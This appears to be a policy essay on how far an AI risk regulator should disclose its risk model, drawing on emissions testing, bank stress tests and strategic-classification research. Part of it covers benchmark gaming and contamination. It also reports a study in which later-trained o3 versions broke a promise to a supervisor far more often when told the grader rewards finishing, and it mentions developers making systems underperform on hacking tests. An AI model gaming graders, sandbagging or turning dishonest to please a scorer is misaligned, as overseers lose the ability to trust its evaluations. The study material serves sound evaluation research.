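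The limits did lead to a large cut in real emissions. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average fell by 28% and the ICCT's estimate of real emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from battery cars, since the real emissions of other cars fell by only 1%. A battery car has no exhaust in the laboratory or on the road, so its maker can't tune it to emit less only during the test. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be to remove a dangerous feature altogether, so that neither testers nor attackers can use it.

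### Fitting an AI system to the test

Most measured evidence of tuning in AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. A score can overstate a system's ability because the developer deliberately fitted the system to the test, reported only the best result, or accidentally let test material into the training data. Anyone who sees only the score cannot tell these causes apart.

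On the ranking site Chatbot Arena, a developer can fit its system to the test without knowing the questions in advance. Visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some systems have been fitted too closely to the formats and subjects popular there.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such fitting could help. They trained versions of a system on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from the Arena. On a test made from Arena-style questions, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against a rival system, while the version with 70% won 49.9%. The extra data did little for other tasks. The experiment doesn't show what any company actually did, but some had much better access to Arena data than others. Singh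 and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it.

### Many attempts, one published score

The same study found that the Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a system privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use. Similarly, the cars tested in European laboratories had been specially prepared.

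The researchers entered two identical copies of one system to see what a company gains from repeated attempts. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other systems ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference. Two different versions of a larger system scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other systems between them. On the Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the votes.

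The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If 27 versions were equally good, and chance errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the top scorer also tends to pick a system that voters prefer, and part of its gain is a real improvement. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and the Arena's organisers disputed parts of the study. But the calculation above doesn't rely on the study's data.

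A risk regulator that accepted developers' own measurements would have the same problem. In the running example, safeguards block 80% of harmful requests. If the developer tests them on 100 random requests, the result will vary by about 4 percentage points from one test to the next. If it runs ten such tests and submits the best result, it can expect to report about 86%. Modelled harm then falls from $30 million to about $21 million, even though the system hasn't changed.

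### Test questions in the training data

Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes published test questions and their answers. This can inflate a developer's score even when the developer didn't intend it.

Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions that match the old ones. In 2024 a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, wrote about 1,200 school arithmetic problems to resemble a well-known public set. Some systems scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the leading ones scored about the same on both sets.

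Scale AI's 2025 programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has one part from public code and another from companies' private code. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. These gaps are proportionally larger than those in the arithmetic study, but they are weaker evidence that the systems had seen the public tasks. The private code may be harder, whereas the researchers in the arithmetic study tried to match the difficulty.

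In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. It had found that leading systems, including its competitors', could reproduce the original solutions to some tasks from memory. Another reason was that many of the tasks that systems still failed had faulty marking.

Exposure to a test can make an AI system look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the test measures. If a system has seen the harmful requests that testers use to check its safeguards, it may refuse those and still answer similar ones, which makes it look safer than it is. On a test of hacking skill, memorised answers make the system look more dangerous. SaferAI's cyber risk models take their inputs from tests of hacking skill, so accidental exposure would raise their estimates of risk, and a developer that wanted a low estimate would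 have to make its system do worse on them.

### Tuning without intent

Engineers can also tune a system to a test through ordinary development choices. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer usually finishes with several candidate versions, each better at different things, and may choose one because it has a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard. Each choice may be reasonable, but after many of them the system will tend to suit the leaderboard more than its users.

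Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a system's answers, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. The developer wants a system that does the task properly. But as long as the grader rewards good work, a system that has learned to produce whatever the grader rewards will score just as well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task but that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced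 a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more often across 14 other programming tests, which mostly concerned harmless matters of style. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties who were not graders, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. So the late version had become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to documents in general.

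This evidence bears directly on safety tests, because the late version was honest or dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. Training produced this result without anyone at OpenAI having to want it. The evidence is limited, though, because the strength of the trend varied between tests and developers normally add safety training before they release a system.

### What a published risk model would make worse

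The consequences of publishing a risk model depend on which kind of tuning a regulator has in mind, and they differ from the consequences of publishing the test items:

| Cause of a misleading score | If the regulator publishes test items | If it publishes pathways, equations and parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate fitting | Much worse | Worse |
| Selective reporting | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
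| Accidental exposure | Much worse | Little change |

A developer that wants to fit its system to the risk model gains most from the list of pathways, which shows where safeguards will count. It still has to build something that passes the tests on those pathways. If the tests use new requests each time, a filter built to match old ones won't be enough, and some of the developer's work will lower real risk. A developer that has the test items can skip that work. About three-quarters of the gap for 2014 cars came from the way makers ran the tests, so most of the European evidence concerns the harm from a predictable test procedure, not from a published risk calculation.

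A developer can report selectively even when the risk model is secret, because it only needs to be able to repeat a measurement and choose which result to submit. Publishing the model's equations would show the developer which measurements are most worth repeating. With published test items, it could also practice in private as often as it liked.

Equations and parameters contain no answers for a system to memorise, so accidental exposure to them should matter much less. The o3 experiment suggests a possible exception. Documents about what a grader rewards were enough to change a system's behaviour, and a regulator's published scoring criteria would probably end up in the training data of later systems. Those criteria might not have the same effect, because the documents in the experiment were specially written and described the grader used in training, whereas a regulator would be an outside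 assessor. The risk would be greater if a developer also used the regulator's criteria to grade its systems during training.

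## How much to disclose: what formal models of secrecy show

Publishing a risk model makes it easier for developers to tune their products to it, but if the model is secret, a developer that can't predict its result may shelve a useful product that the regulator would have approved. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, weigh these effects for banks and find that a secret test beats a published one if the regulator is free to make it easier or harder, and that telling banks part of the result is sometimes better still. Both findings rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

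### A bank, a regulator and a risky asset

In a longer draft of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2020) describe a game between one bank and one regulator. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, whose value in a crisis is ω (omega). The bank knows ω. The regulator knows only s, the value that its own model predicts. A higher ω makes a higher s more likely, but s contains errors. The game has five steps:

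1. The regulator commits to a pass mark, s_p, and to either revealing s or keeping it secret.
2. The bank learns ω and the regulator learns s.
3. The regulator reveals s, if that is its policy.
4. The bank buys one of the assets.
5. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky one passes if s is at least s_p.

Buying the safe asset is worth zero to both the bank and society. If the bank buys the risky asset and passes the test, the bank gains u(ω) and society gains v(ω). If it fails the test, it must swap the risky asset for the safe one and loses c, while society gets zero. The bank's interests conflict with society's because u(ω) is never negative, but v(ω) is positive only when ω is above a threshold, ω_r. This difference arises because other people bear part of the damage when a bank gets into trouble.

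If the regulator reveals s, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass the test, even if it knows the asset is worse than the regulator's model predicts. In Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary for general readers, Leitner and Williams compare a good prediction to a green light. This gaming is narrower than tuning, because the bank can choose what to buy but can't change s. It resembles the earlier example of a bank lending more in a region where the Federal Reserve's model underestimates defaults.

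Under secrecy, the bank has to estimate its chance of passing, p, and it buys the risky asset only if

p × u(ω) − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank buys only when ω reaches a certain threshold. The regulator benefits because the bank now acts on what it knows about the asset. But if the pass mark or the cost of failing is high, this threshold rises above ω_r, and the bank turns down assets that would have benefited society.

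With a fixed pass mark, publication is therefore better when secrecy would make the bank much too cautious. If the regulator can choose the pass mark, secrecy is always better, because the regulator can start with the best pass mark for a published test and make the test secret. If the bank doesn't become too cautious, the only effect is to prevent some harmful purchases. If it does, the regulator can lower the pass mark until the bank buys exactly the assets with ω above ω_r. The bank then buys only good assets, and more of them pass than before.

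### The same choice for AI releases

Suppose a release earns an AI developer $10 million if it passes the regulator's test and costs the developer $30 million if it fails. Under a secret test with a 40% chance of failure, the developer expects to lose $6 million (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6), so it holds the release back. If an easier test cuts the chance of failure to 20%, the developer expects to gain $2 million and goes ahead. The developer breaks even when the chance of failure is 25%.

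If the regulator publishes the stricter model instead, the developer can see which releases will pass, and those 60% go ahead. Suppose a safe release is worth $12 million to society and a wrongly passed one costs society $40 million. If w of every 60 releases that pass are dangerous, society gains 12 × (60 − w) − 40w = 720 − 52w million dollars from those 60. Disclosure therefore beats holding everything back as long as fewer than about 14 of the 60 are dangerous.

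The regulator could also use the easier test and keep it secret. How well that works depends on what the developer knows. Suppose 80 of the developer's 100 planned releases are safe. The stricter test passes 70% of the safe releases and 20% of the dangerous ones, while the easier test passes 85% and 60%. Overall, the tests still fail 40% and 20% of releases, as before. If the developer knows which releases are dangerous, it expects to gain $4 million from each safe release it submits to the easier secret test and lose $6 million from each dangerous one, so it submits only the safe ones.

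| Test | Safe releases | Dangerous releases | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter, published | 56 | 4 | $512 million |
| Easier, published | 68 | 12 | $336 million |
| Easier, secret, and the developer knows which releases are dangerous | 68 | 0 | $816 million |
| Easier, secret, and the developer can't tell | 68 | 12 | $336 million |

Secrecy helps only when the developer knows something the regulator doesn't. A bank probably knows its own loans better than its supervisor does. An AI developer knows its system better than the regulator does, but may know no more about how criminals will use it. If the developer can't tell its safe releases from its dangerous ones, the regulator does better by publishing the stricter test.

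The table leaves out tuning, which would count against publication. The stricter test rejects 16 dangerous releases. If the developer used the published model to tune 13 of them until they passed, society would be worse off than with no releases.

### Telling developers part of the result

A secret test deters a developer only if failing is expensive enough. If a failure costs the developer $2 million instead of $30 million, it will submit anything with more than a one-in-six chance of passing. Dangerous releases have a one-in-five chance of passing the stricter test, so it submits those too. The result is 56 safe releases and 4 dangerous ones, the same as if the model were public.

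The regulator can improve on this by revealing only its best results. Suppose its model gives three grades:

| | Clear pass | Narrow pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 safe releases | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| 20 dangerous releases | 1 | 3 | 16 |

The regulator promises to tell the developer in advance about every clear pass and to say nothing about the rest. Of the 19 dangerous releases that get no notice, 3 would pass, slightly less than one in six, so the developer holds all 19 back. A safe release without a notice has a 57% chance of passing, so the developer submits it. Customers get 56 safe releases and 1 dangerous one, worth $632 million to society, compared with $512 million under either full secrecy or full publication. The regulator could instead make the secret test so hard that only clear passes got through. That would deter every dangerous release, but only 24 safe ones would pass,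 worth $288 million.

Leitner and Williams call this a cutoff rule. The regulator reveals whether s is above a second level, s_d, which here is higher than the pass mark, s_p. F(x|ω) is the probability that the model's prediction is below x when the true value is ω. Without any disclosure, the chance of passing is 1 − F(s_p|ω). If the regulator follows the cutoff rule and does not announce that s is above s_d, the chance drops to 1 − F(s_p|ω)/F(s_d|ω). For the dangerous releases, it falls from 1 − 16/20 (20%) to 1 − 16/19 (about 16%).

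Leitner and Williams find that when the regulator also chooses the pass mark, this kind of disclosure helps most if the bank loses little by failing or is very keen on the risky asset. Their 2023 abstract adds cases in which a capital shortfall does little damage. This last condition is a reason for caution with AI, since a developer notified of a clear pass can also go ahead with a dangerous release that the model has misjudged. In the example, the very hard secret test would be better than the notices if a wrongly passed release cost society more than $384 million.

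When the law fixes the pass mark at a level that makes firms too cautious, the regulator should do the reverse and reveal the worst results. In the earlier example with the stricter test and the $30 million cost of failing, the developer held everything back because a safe release had only a 70% chance of passing. The regulator could warn it about the releases that would fail by the widest margin. If these include 8 of the 24 safe failures and 12 of the 16 dangerous ones, the remaining safe releases have a 78% chance of passing and the remaining dangerous ones have a 50% chance, so the developer submits only the safe ones.

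A cutoff rule is the best of the rules that reveal which range s falls in, but more complicated rules can do better. Let T(s) be the lowest ω at which the bank will still buy after hearing the regulator's message. Leitner and Williams prove that, when a secret test would leave the bank too reckless, the best T(s) never falls as s rises towards the pass mark and never rises after that. They call this rule single-peaked. The regulator sends one message for the highest passes and the lowest failures, and another for results nearer the pass mark. A bank that knows its asset is terrible will suspect that the first message means a very low score, so it stays cautious where a plain notice of a clear pass would have reassured it. An agency would probably struggle to defend such a message in court.

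Even the simple rule requires the regulator to keep its word. After seeing a very good result, the regulator would rather stay silent, because silence keeps the firm careful.

### One pass mark for very different firms

Secrecy is no longer always better than publication when the regulator has to apply one pass mark to firms that differ a lot. An easy test that reassures a cautious firm will also encourage a reckless one to take risks. Leitner and Williams simulate banks whose cost of failing varies around the same median, and find that secrecy is better when the costs are similar and publication is better when they vary widely.

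Suppose the regulator oversees two developers, each with 100 planned releases like those above. Failing the test costs the first developer $30 million and the second $2 million, and both know which of their releases are dangerous. Under the easier secret test, the first submits only safe releases and the second submits everything, for a total value of $1,152 million. Publishing the stricter test yields $1,024 million. Secrecy is still better, but publication would be better if each wrongly passed release cost society more than $72 million.

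A secretive regulator should find it easier to deal with only a few frontier developers, because it could study each one and set a separate pass mark for it. However, separate pass marks would be hard to reconcile with equal treatment, and a threshold written into a statute would rule them out. The developers may also differ widely. A rejected release could ruin a start-up with one product but barely affect a company that earns most of its money from advertising.

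In the first version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2017) also consider that failing a firm may be wasteful for society, as well as harmful to the firm. Publishing the model can then be the better policy both when failing would hurt the firm very badly and when it would hurt the firm very little. If failing would hurt it very badly, secrecy deters the firm from good projects. If failing would hurt it very little, secrecy deters almost nothing, and the regulator rejects many finished projects that the firm would never have started if it had seen the model.

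### Announcing what the test will cover

A regulator may have time to check only some of the pathways in its model. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studies this problem using the example of police who can't watch a whole road. When drivers don't know where the police are, they slow down everywhere if the expected fine is high enough and speed everywhere if it is too low. In the second case, the police do better to announce which stretch they are watching, because drivers will at least slow down there.

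In an invented AI version, a regulator can test two of ten pathways, and protecting each pathway costs the developer $1 million. If the regulator keeps its choice secret, each pathway has a 20% chance of being tested. With a $6 million penalty for leaving a tested pathway unprotected, the expected penalty is $1.2 million per pathway, so the developer protects all ten. With a $4 million penalty, the expected penalty is $0.8 million, so the developer protects none. If the regulator announces the two pathways, the developer protects those two in either case. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils for whom learning takes a lot of effort. The AI equivalent of these pupils would be a developer whose safeguards are expensive compared with the penalties it expects.

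### Hiding how the score is calculated

A regulator's other option is to announce the tasks but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study this option in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't predict the questions. In the paper's model, a worer has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the worker knows how much each task counts, they concentrate on the easier one. The employer can instead publish two scoring formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the worker has finished.

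Suppose a developer can add 22 points of protection on pathway A, 20 on pathway B, or half of each. It doesn't know which of two equally likely formulas will be used to score it. One weights A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and the other does the reverse. Putting everything into A scores 17.6 under the first formula and 4.4 under the second, an average of 11. Splitting the work scores 10.8 and 10.2, an average of 10.5. Only a developer that dislikes uncertainty will split the work. This is why opacity fails in Ederer and colleagues' model when the worker isn't risk-averse enough. It also fails when the employer has little need for balanced work, or when the worker has no private knowledge to exploit. Even when opacity succeeds, the employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk.

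A passing threshold can lead a developer to split its work even if it doesn't dislike risk. If it needs 10 points to pass, splitting the work always succeeds, while concentrating on A succeeds half the time. But if it needs 12, splitting always fails, and the developer is better off gambling on A. Random weights also give the developer no reason to work on a pathway that neither formula includes.

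### When firms guess wrong

Firms that can't see a rule will try to work it out, and their mistakes can harm the regulator as well. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the increase in wrong decisions when a rule is secret instead of public. It assumes that the rule-maker has already made the rule stricter to allow for gaming.

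For example, suppose applicants with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass, but everyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points, so the pass mark is set at 70. If the pass mark is public, everyone who deserves to pass can reach 70 and does, and everyone else fails. Suppose instead that it is secret and applicants guess it is 68. Those with true scores between 50 and 68 raise them only to 68, and those between 68 and 70 don't inflate theirs at all. All of them fail, so a 2-point error in the guess causes wrong decisions across a 20-point range. If applicants guess 72, only those between 50 and 52 wrongly fail, because they think they can't reach the pass mark and don't try.

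Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy reduced the accuracy of decisions by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, about half of the deserving ones who would have passed under a public rule failed. Secrecy can also make decisions more accurate, and a rule-maker who could predict the applicants' guesses could allow for them. But the result supports, for a different reason, Leitner and Williams's conclusion that a regulator shouldn't combine a secret test with a high bar.

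Applicants with few contacts on Prosper did worst because they had fewer decisions to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which decisions are unfair between groups because some groups have less access to other people's scores. A secret AI risk model would similarly favour a large developer with many past assessments over a new one.

Firms may also manipulate the figures they report to a regulator. Zhao, in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, models a bank that can do this and, contrary to the usual advice, recommends disclosing more of the test when the bank is more inclined to manipulate its report. This recommendation applies most directly to an AI regulator that relies on figures from developers' own tests, such as the share of requests blocked.

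### Model monoculture

In the models discussed so far, each firm affects only its own result. Rhee and Dogra (2024), in *Stress tests and model monoculture*, examine what happens when many firms try to satisfy the same imperfect test. They study the disclosure of test results, but publishing a risk model would also give firms an incentive to copy whatever the regulator considers safe.

*Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, an early draft by Dogra and Rhee (2017), sets out the mechanism in a model of bank stress tests. Some banks hold good conventional assets, some hold good unusual assets that would pay off in a different kind of crisis, and some are bad. The regulator can recognise the good conventional banks but can't tell the good unusual ones from the bad. If it publishes its results, investors lend only to the conventional banks. Banks foresee this and choose conventional assets,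 so the whole system suffers if those assets fail.

The regulator should publish if bad banks are either very common or very rare, and stay silent otherwise. If they are very common, investors won't lend to any bank without seeing the results. If they are very rare, investors will assume that a bank without the regulator's approval is probably just unusual.

Secrecy doesn't prevent monoculture, since the largest US banks' portfolios were already converging when the Federal Reserve's stress-test equations were secret. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, find that this convergence increased the banks' contributions to systemic risk. Gandhi and Purnanandam (2023), in *United They Fall*, found no similar convergence in the risks of untested banks or other companies. Leitner and Williams suggest that even the example loan portfolios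 the Federal Reserve began to publish in 2019 could make banks more alike, since banks would know how the test treats those loans and prefer them.

For AI, similar safeguards are less of a problem than similar risk models. Suppose four developers can choose between two equally good filters, and a new attack technique has an independent 10% chance of defeating each filter. If all four use the same filter, there is a 10% chance that the technique works on every system. If two developers use one filter and two use the other, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that the technique works on at least one system rises to 19%. Attackers can choose which system to use, so variety could make an attack more likely to succeed if it needs only one vulnerable system.

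Variety in risk models is more clearly useful, because one warning may be enough. If the regulator and four developers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a pathway, and their mistakes are independent, they will all overlook it about 0.2% of the time. If the developers copy the regulator's model, they will all overlook it 30% of the time. Their mistakes would never be fully independent, but the gap between the two figures is wide. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors both build their own models.

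Publication weakens a bank's incentive to measure its own risk. In Leitner and Williams's game, if measuring that risk costs money, a bank will pay to do it only when the regulator's result is secret, because otherwise it can look up whether it will pass. They add that secrecy could also lead a bank to put its effort into predicting the regulator's test, since a model that does this may be cheaper to build than one that measures the risk.

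### Repeated tests, leaks and an uncertain regulator

The bank in Leitner and Williams's model takes the test once, but real firms learn from earlier rounds, as banks did when their stress-test losses became predictable. If the developer in the example fully understood the easier secret test after one round, society would gain $816 million in the first round and $336 million in each later one. The average gain would be $576 million over two rounds and $496 million over three, compared with $512 million from publishing the stricter test. To keep secrecy the better choice, the regulator would therefore have to replace its model or tighten the test by the third round.

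*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the upper limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher when people give more weight to older rules. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 10. Actual mistakes could be far fewer, but the result suggests that frequently changing a secret rule can backfire if firms keep reacting to old versions.

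A leak would have the same effect as learning, but all at once. In the example, the easier secret test remains the better choice as long as the chance of a leak is below about 63%. That limit falls as the damage to society from a wrongly passed release grows. It would be about 45% if the damage were $100 million instead of $40 million.

Staff who leave the regulator for a developer may leak a risk model without taking any documents. They would probably forget most of the parameters, but they would remember which pathways the model covers. If only one developer hires such a person, it gains an advantage over its competitors, and the regulator may go on trusting a test that no longer deters that developer. Conversely, a regulator that hires from developers learns more about how dangerous their systems are, so it depends less on the developers' private knowledge.

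The regulator in the game also knows exactly how reliable its own model is. In a numerical example with a fixed pass mark, Leitner and Williams mix the model's predictions with pure noise. Secrecy is better when noise makes up between 7% and 66% of the mixture, and publication is better outside that range. The regulator hardly needs the bank's knowledge when there is very little noise, and when there is a great deal, a secret test fails banks almost at random and deters them from investing in good assets. An AI regulator whose parameters come mostly from expert judgement would struggle to tell how noisy its model is, or to choose the right pass mark for a secret test.

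The game also ignores the possibility that publication makes the model more accurate. If outside criticism improved the stricter test until it passed 95% of safe releases and only 5% of dangerous ones, publishing it would be worth $872 million, more than the $816 million from the best secret test in the table. If the test improved only to 90% and 10%, publishing it would be worth $784 million, less than the best secret test.

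## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

A regulator can first decide what happens to a developer that scores badly, then which layers of the model are worth disclosing, then who may see each layer, and finally when. The order matters because the first decision limits the others. For example, if a bad score automatically delays a release, US law makes it hard for the regulator to keep the model's equations secret.

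### Whether the score binds the developer

A binding score gives developers the strongest reason to tune to the model and the strongest legal claim to see it. The Federal Reserve raised the most binding option in 2025, when it asked whether it should write its stress-test models into its regulations. Banks would then know exactly how they would be assessed, but every correction to the models would require amending a regulation.

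Barr takes the opposite approach. He would separate the stress test from capital requirements, an idea for which he cites a 2024 paper by Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor. General requirements would rise to replace the capital that the test now adds, though most banks outside the largest group would keep the 2.5% minimum buffer. The Fed could then change its models without consulting anyone. If its tests kept showing that a general requirement was too low or too high, it would revise that requirement through notice and comment.

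General rules fit individual firms less well than a risk threshold does. Suppose a second AI developer faces a tenth as many attempts on every pathway as the developer in the running example, so that its modelled harm is $3 million a year and its real harm is $4.6 million. A general rule that every developer must block 90% of attempts would prevent $23 million of harm at the first developer and $2.3 million at the second, for the same amount of work. A $15 million risk threshold would have required nothing of the second developer. A general rule of 80% would also require nothing of it, but would not reduce harm at the first.

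Barr's plan would be harder to carry out for AI. He can replace the test with more capital because capital absorbs losses from any source, and he can use years of test results to work out how much more is needed. An AI regulator has no such record, and no single requirement protects against every kind of misuse. It could still require measures that help however the misuse happens, such as releasing a system to a few customers first or being able to withdraw it quickly.

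Separation also leaves some incentive to tune to the model. Barr wants the Fed to keep publishing each bank's results so that investors can react to them, and a bank that fears their reaction will still want a good score. An AI developer would worry about its customers' reaction in the same way. But a regulator that uses its model only to prompt questions can correct a mistake after hearing the developer's answer, whereas an automatic delay would harm the developer before the mistake could be corrected. That is a good reason to start with a non-binding score while the model is new.

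### Weighing each layer

Publishing a layer makes sense when outsiders are likely to find errors in it, and when developers would gain little from seeing it or would soon work it out anyway. The list of pathways is an example of this trade-off.

Suppose that a developer that knows the list moves staff away from pathway C, which leaves real harm at $47 million a year, and that a developer that doesn't know it improves its safeguards everywhere, which brings real harm down to $23 million. If someone tells the regulator about C, the regulator adds it to the model and the developer has to protect all three pathways, so real harm is again $23 million. Let p be the chance that outsiders report C once the list is public, and q the chance that the developer would have worked out a secret list from its scores. In millions of dollars:

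Expected harm with a public list = 47 − 24p

Expected harm with a secret list = 23 + 24q

The public list is better when p + q is more than 1. If the developer has a 70% chance of working out the list, publication is better if outsiders have more than a 30% chance of noticing the gap. If the developer has little chance of working it out, publication is better only if outsiders are almost certain to notice the gap.

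A regulator can also show the list to a few reviewers in confidence. If they have an even chance of finding C under either policy, the difference between the two policies halves, so a wrong decision about publication does less harm. But the reviewers would probably find the obvious gaps, and the public would be less likely to find those that remain, which would weaken the case for publishing.

It is easier to decide whether to publish the equations and parameters. Anyone with the equations can check the arithmetic, and without the parameters a developer learns little from them beyond which inputs the model uses. With the parameters, the developer also learns that a point of blocking on B lowers its score twice as much as a point on A, so it may work on B first. That is the right priority if the figures are correct. Wrong figures could misdirect its effort, but the plug-in hybrid case showed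 that firms can profit from a wrong number even without seeing it, and that outsiders need to see it to prove it wrong. The parameters of an AI risk model rest largely on expert judgement, so they need outside checking more than most parameters do.

There is less reason to publish test items, because a developer that has them can prepare for them without making its system any safer. Outsiders do find faulty items, but a few reviewers can check the marking almost as well as the public can.

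A regulator can publish its rules for writing scenarios and decide separately whether to publish each scenario. The Federal Reserve considered this in 2025. Its new guides for variables such as share prices would make each year's scenario fairly predictable, so it questioned whether publishing the scenario for comment would add much accountability, except in years when it introduced a new kind of risk. It decided to publish every scenario anyway, for transparency.

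### Information that would help attackers

Tuning is a reason to keep information from developers. A detailed model of cyber or biological misuse could also help attackers, and this is a reason to keep parts of it from the public, while developers may need those same parts to protect their systems. The two concerns therefore exclude different material and different people:

| Information | Would it help a developer tune? | Would it help an attacker? | Who could see it |
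|---|---|---|---|
| The $15 million threshold | A little | No | Everyone |
| Harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones in a test | A lot | Hardly | Reviewers, until the regulator retires them |
| The share that one developer's safeguards block on each pathway | Hardly, since the developer measures it too | Yes, by showing which system is weakest and where | That developer and reviewers |
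| The chance that each step of an attack succeeds | Somewhat | Yes, by showing which steps need more work | Reviewers |
| Wordings that get past a safeguard | A lot | Yes | The developer after the assessment, so that it can fix the fault, and reviewers |

The concerns also last for different lengths of time. Test questions stop being useful for tuning when the regulator stops using them. An attack method stays dangerous until defenders deal with it, which may take weeks for a software flaw and much longer for a biological weakness that no one can patch. A cyber model can be fairly open, because MITRE ATT&CK already catalogues the main techniques and SaferAI has published whole models. For a biological model, the regulator might publish only the broad type of threat, the method and the total, and share the individual steps only with people who have security clearance.

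Sometimes the two concerns conflict. Suppose a researcher privately tells the regulator about pathway C. If the regulator wants to know whether developers neglect pathways they think nobody is counting, it should keep C from them and test them on it without warning. If it wants to stop the $16 million of harm that C does each year, it should tell developers immediately and keep C from everyone else. Software security researchers usually take the second approach, reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it and often waiting about 90 days before publishing. When a pathway is already doing serious harm, the regulator should let developers fix it before testing them on it.

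A regulator can also cite security to hide weak evidence or embarrassing errors. It would help if the regulator had to record whether it withheld each part because of tuning, security or a company's commercial secrets. A reviewer could then object that a supposedly dangerous number is already in a public catalogue, or that a test has been out of use for a year.

### Public, developers or cleared reviewers

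The UK AI Security Institute already publishes some of its material and keeps some confidential. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so anyone can examine it. In 2024, the institute said it would keep details of its evaluation methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information.

An agency can also publish the conditions of a test while keeping its tasks secret. Suppose an AI system broke into a simulated company network on every attempt, but the testers had switched off the AI's safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Someone who knew only the success rate would overestimate how easily the system could break into a well-defended company. Publishing the conditions lets outsiders find the test's weaknesses without seeing its tasks.

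Confidential review goes further, because the reviewer sees the evidence itself. Suppose a developer lets an outside evaluator study internal data on how fast its systems are improving, and the evaluator publishes its conclusions. The developer might still redact the most informative evidence, perhaps to avoid helping competitors catch up rather than to prevent tuning or misuse.

Readers would then know what an informed outsider concluded, but they couldn't check the most important part of the reasoning. They would have more reason to trust the conclusion if the evaluator had also criticised the developer publicly. If no outsider had access, readers would have only the developer's account.

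With a reference model, the regulator would make the redactions, and it has mistakes of its own to hide. Reviewers should therefore be free to publish their conclusions without its approval, apart from a check for dangerous details. They should also be able to say how much of the redacted evidence their conclusions depend on. Readers learn much more from "We found no serious error, and nothing that we relied on is missing from this document" than from "We found no serious error."

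Adding reviewers soon stops being worth the risk. Suppose each has a 30% chance of overlooking a given gap and a 2% chance of leaking the risk model, all independently. With three reviewers, the chance that they all miss the gap is 2.7% and the chance of a leak is about 6%. With ten, the chance of missing it is close to zero, but the chance of a leak is about 18%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the regulator would do better to choose people with different backgrounds than to add more similar ones. That may be difficult, because many of the people who understand AI-assisted attacks work for the developers or hope to. Barring reviewers from joining a developer until a year or two after the review would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also reduce the number of people willing to do the work.

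Showing a layer to developers alone is usually a poor compromise, because developers could exploit it, while academics, rivals' customers and potential victims, who might object to a lenient assumption, would not see it. Two good exceptions are security information that developers need to protect their systems and a developer's own detailed results. A reactor's owner, for example, can obtain the SPAR model of its own plant. Under the Federal Reserve's proposal, a bank could privately see its capital ratio in every quarter of the scenario, which would let it understand its result without exposing sensitive information to competitors.

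### Fixing the system before the scenario appears

If a regulator first fixes what it will test, it can publish a scenario without letting firms prepare for it. In the 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve instead released the proposed scenarios more than two months before the balance-sheet date. Lisa Cook, a member of its board, warned in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that this gave banks "a window to change their answers", for example by reshuffling their bonds.

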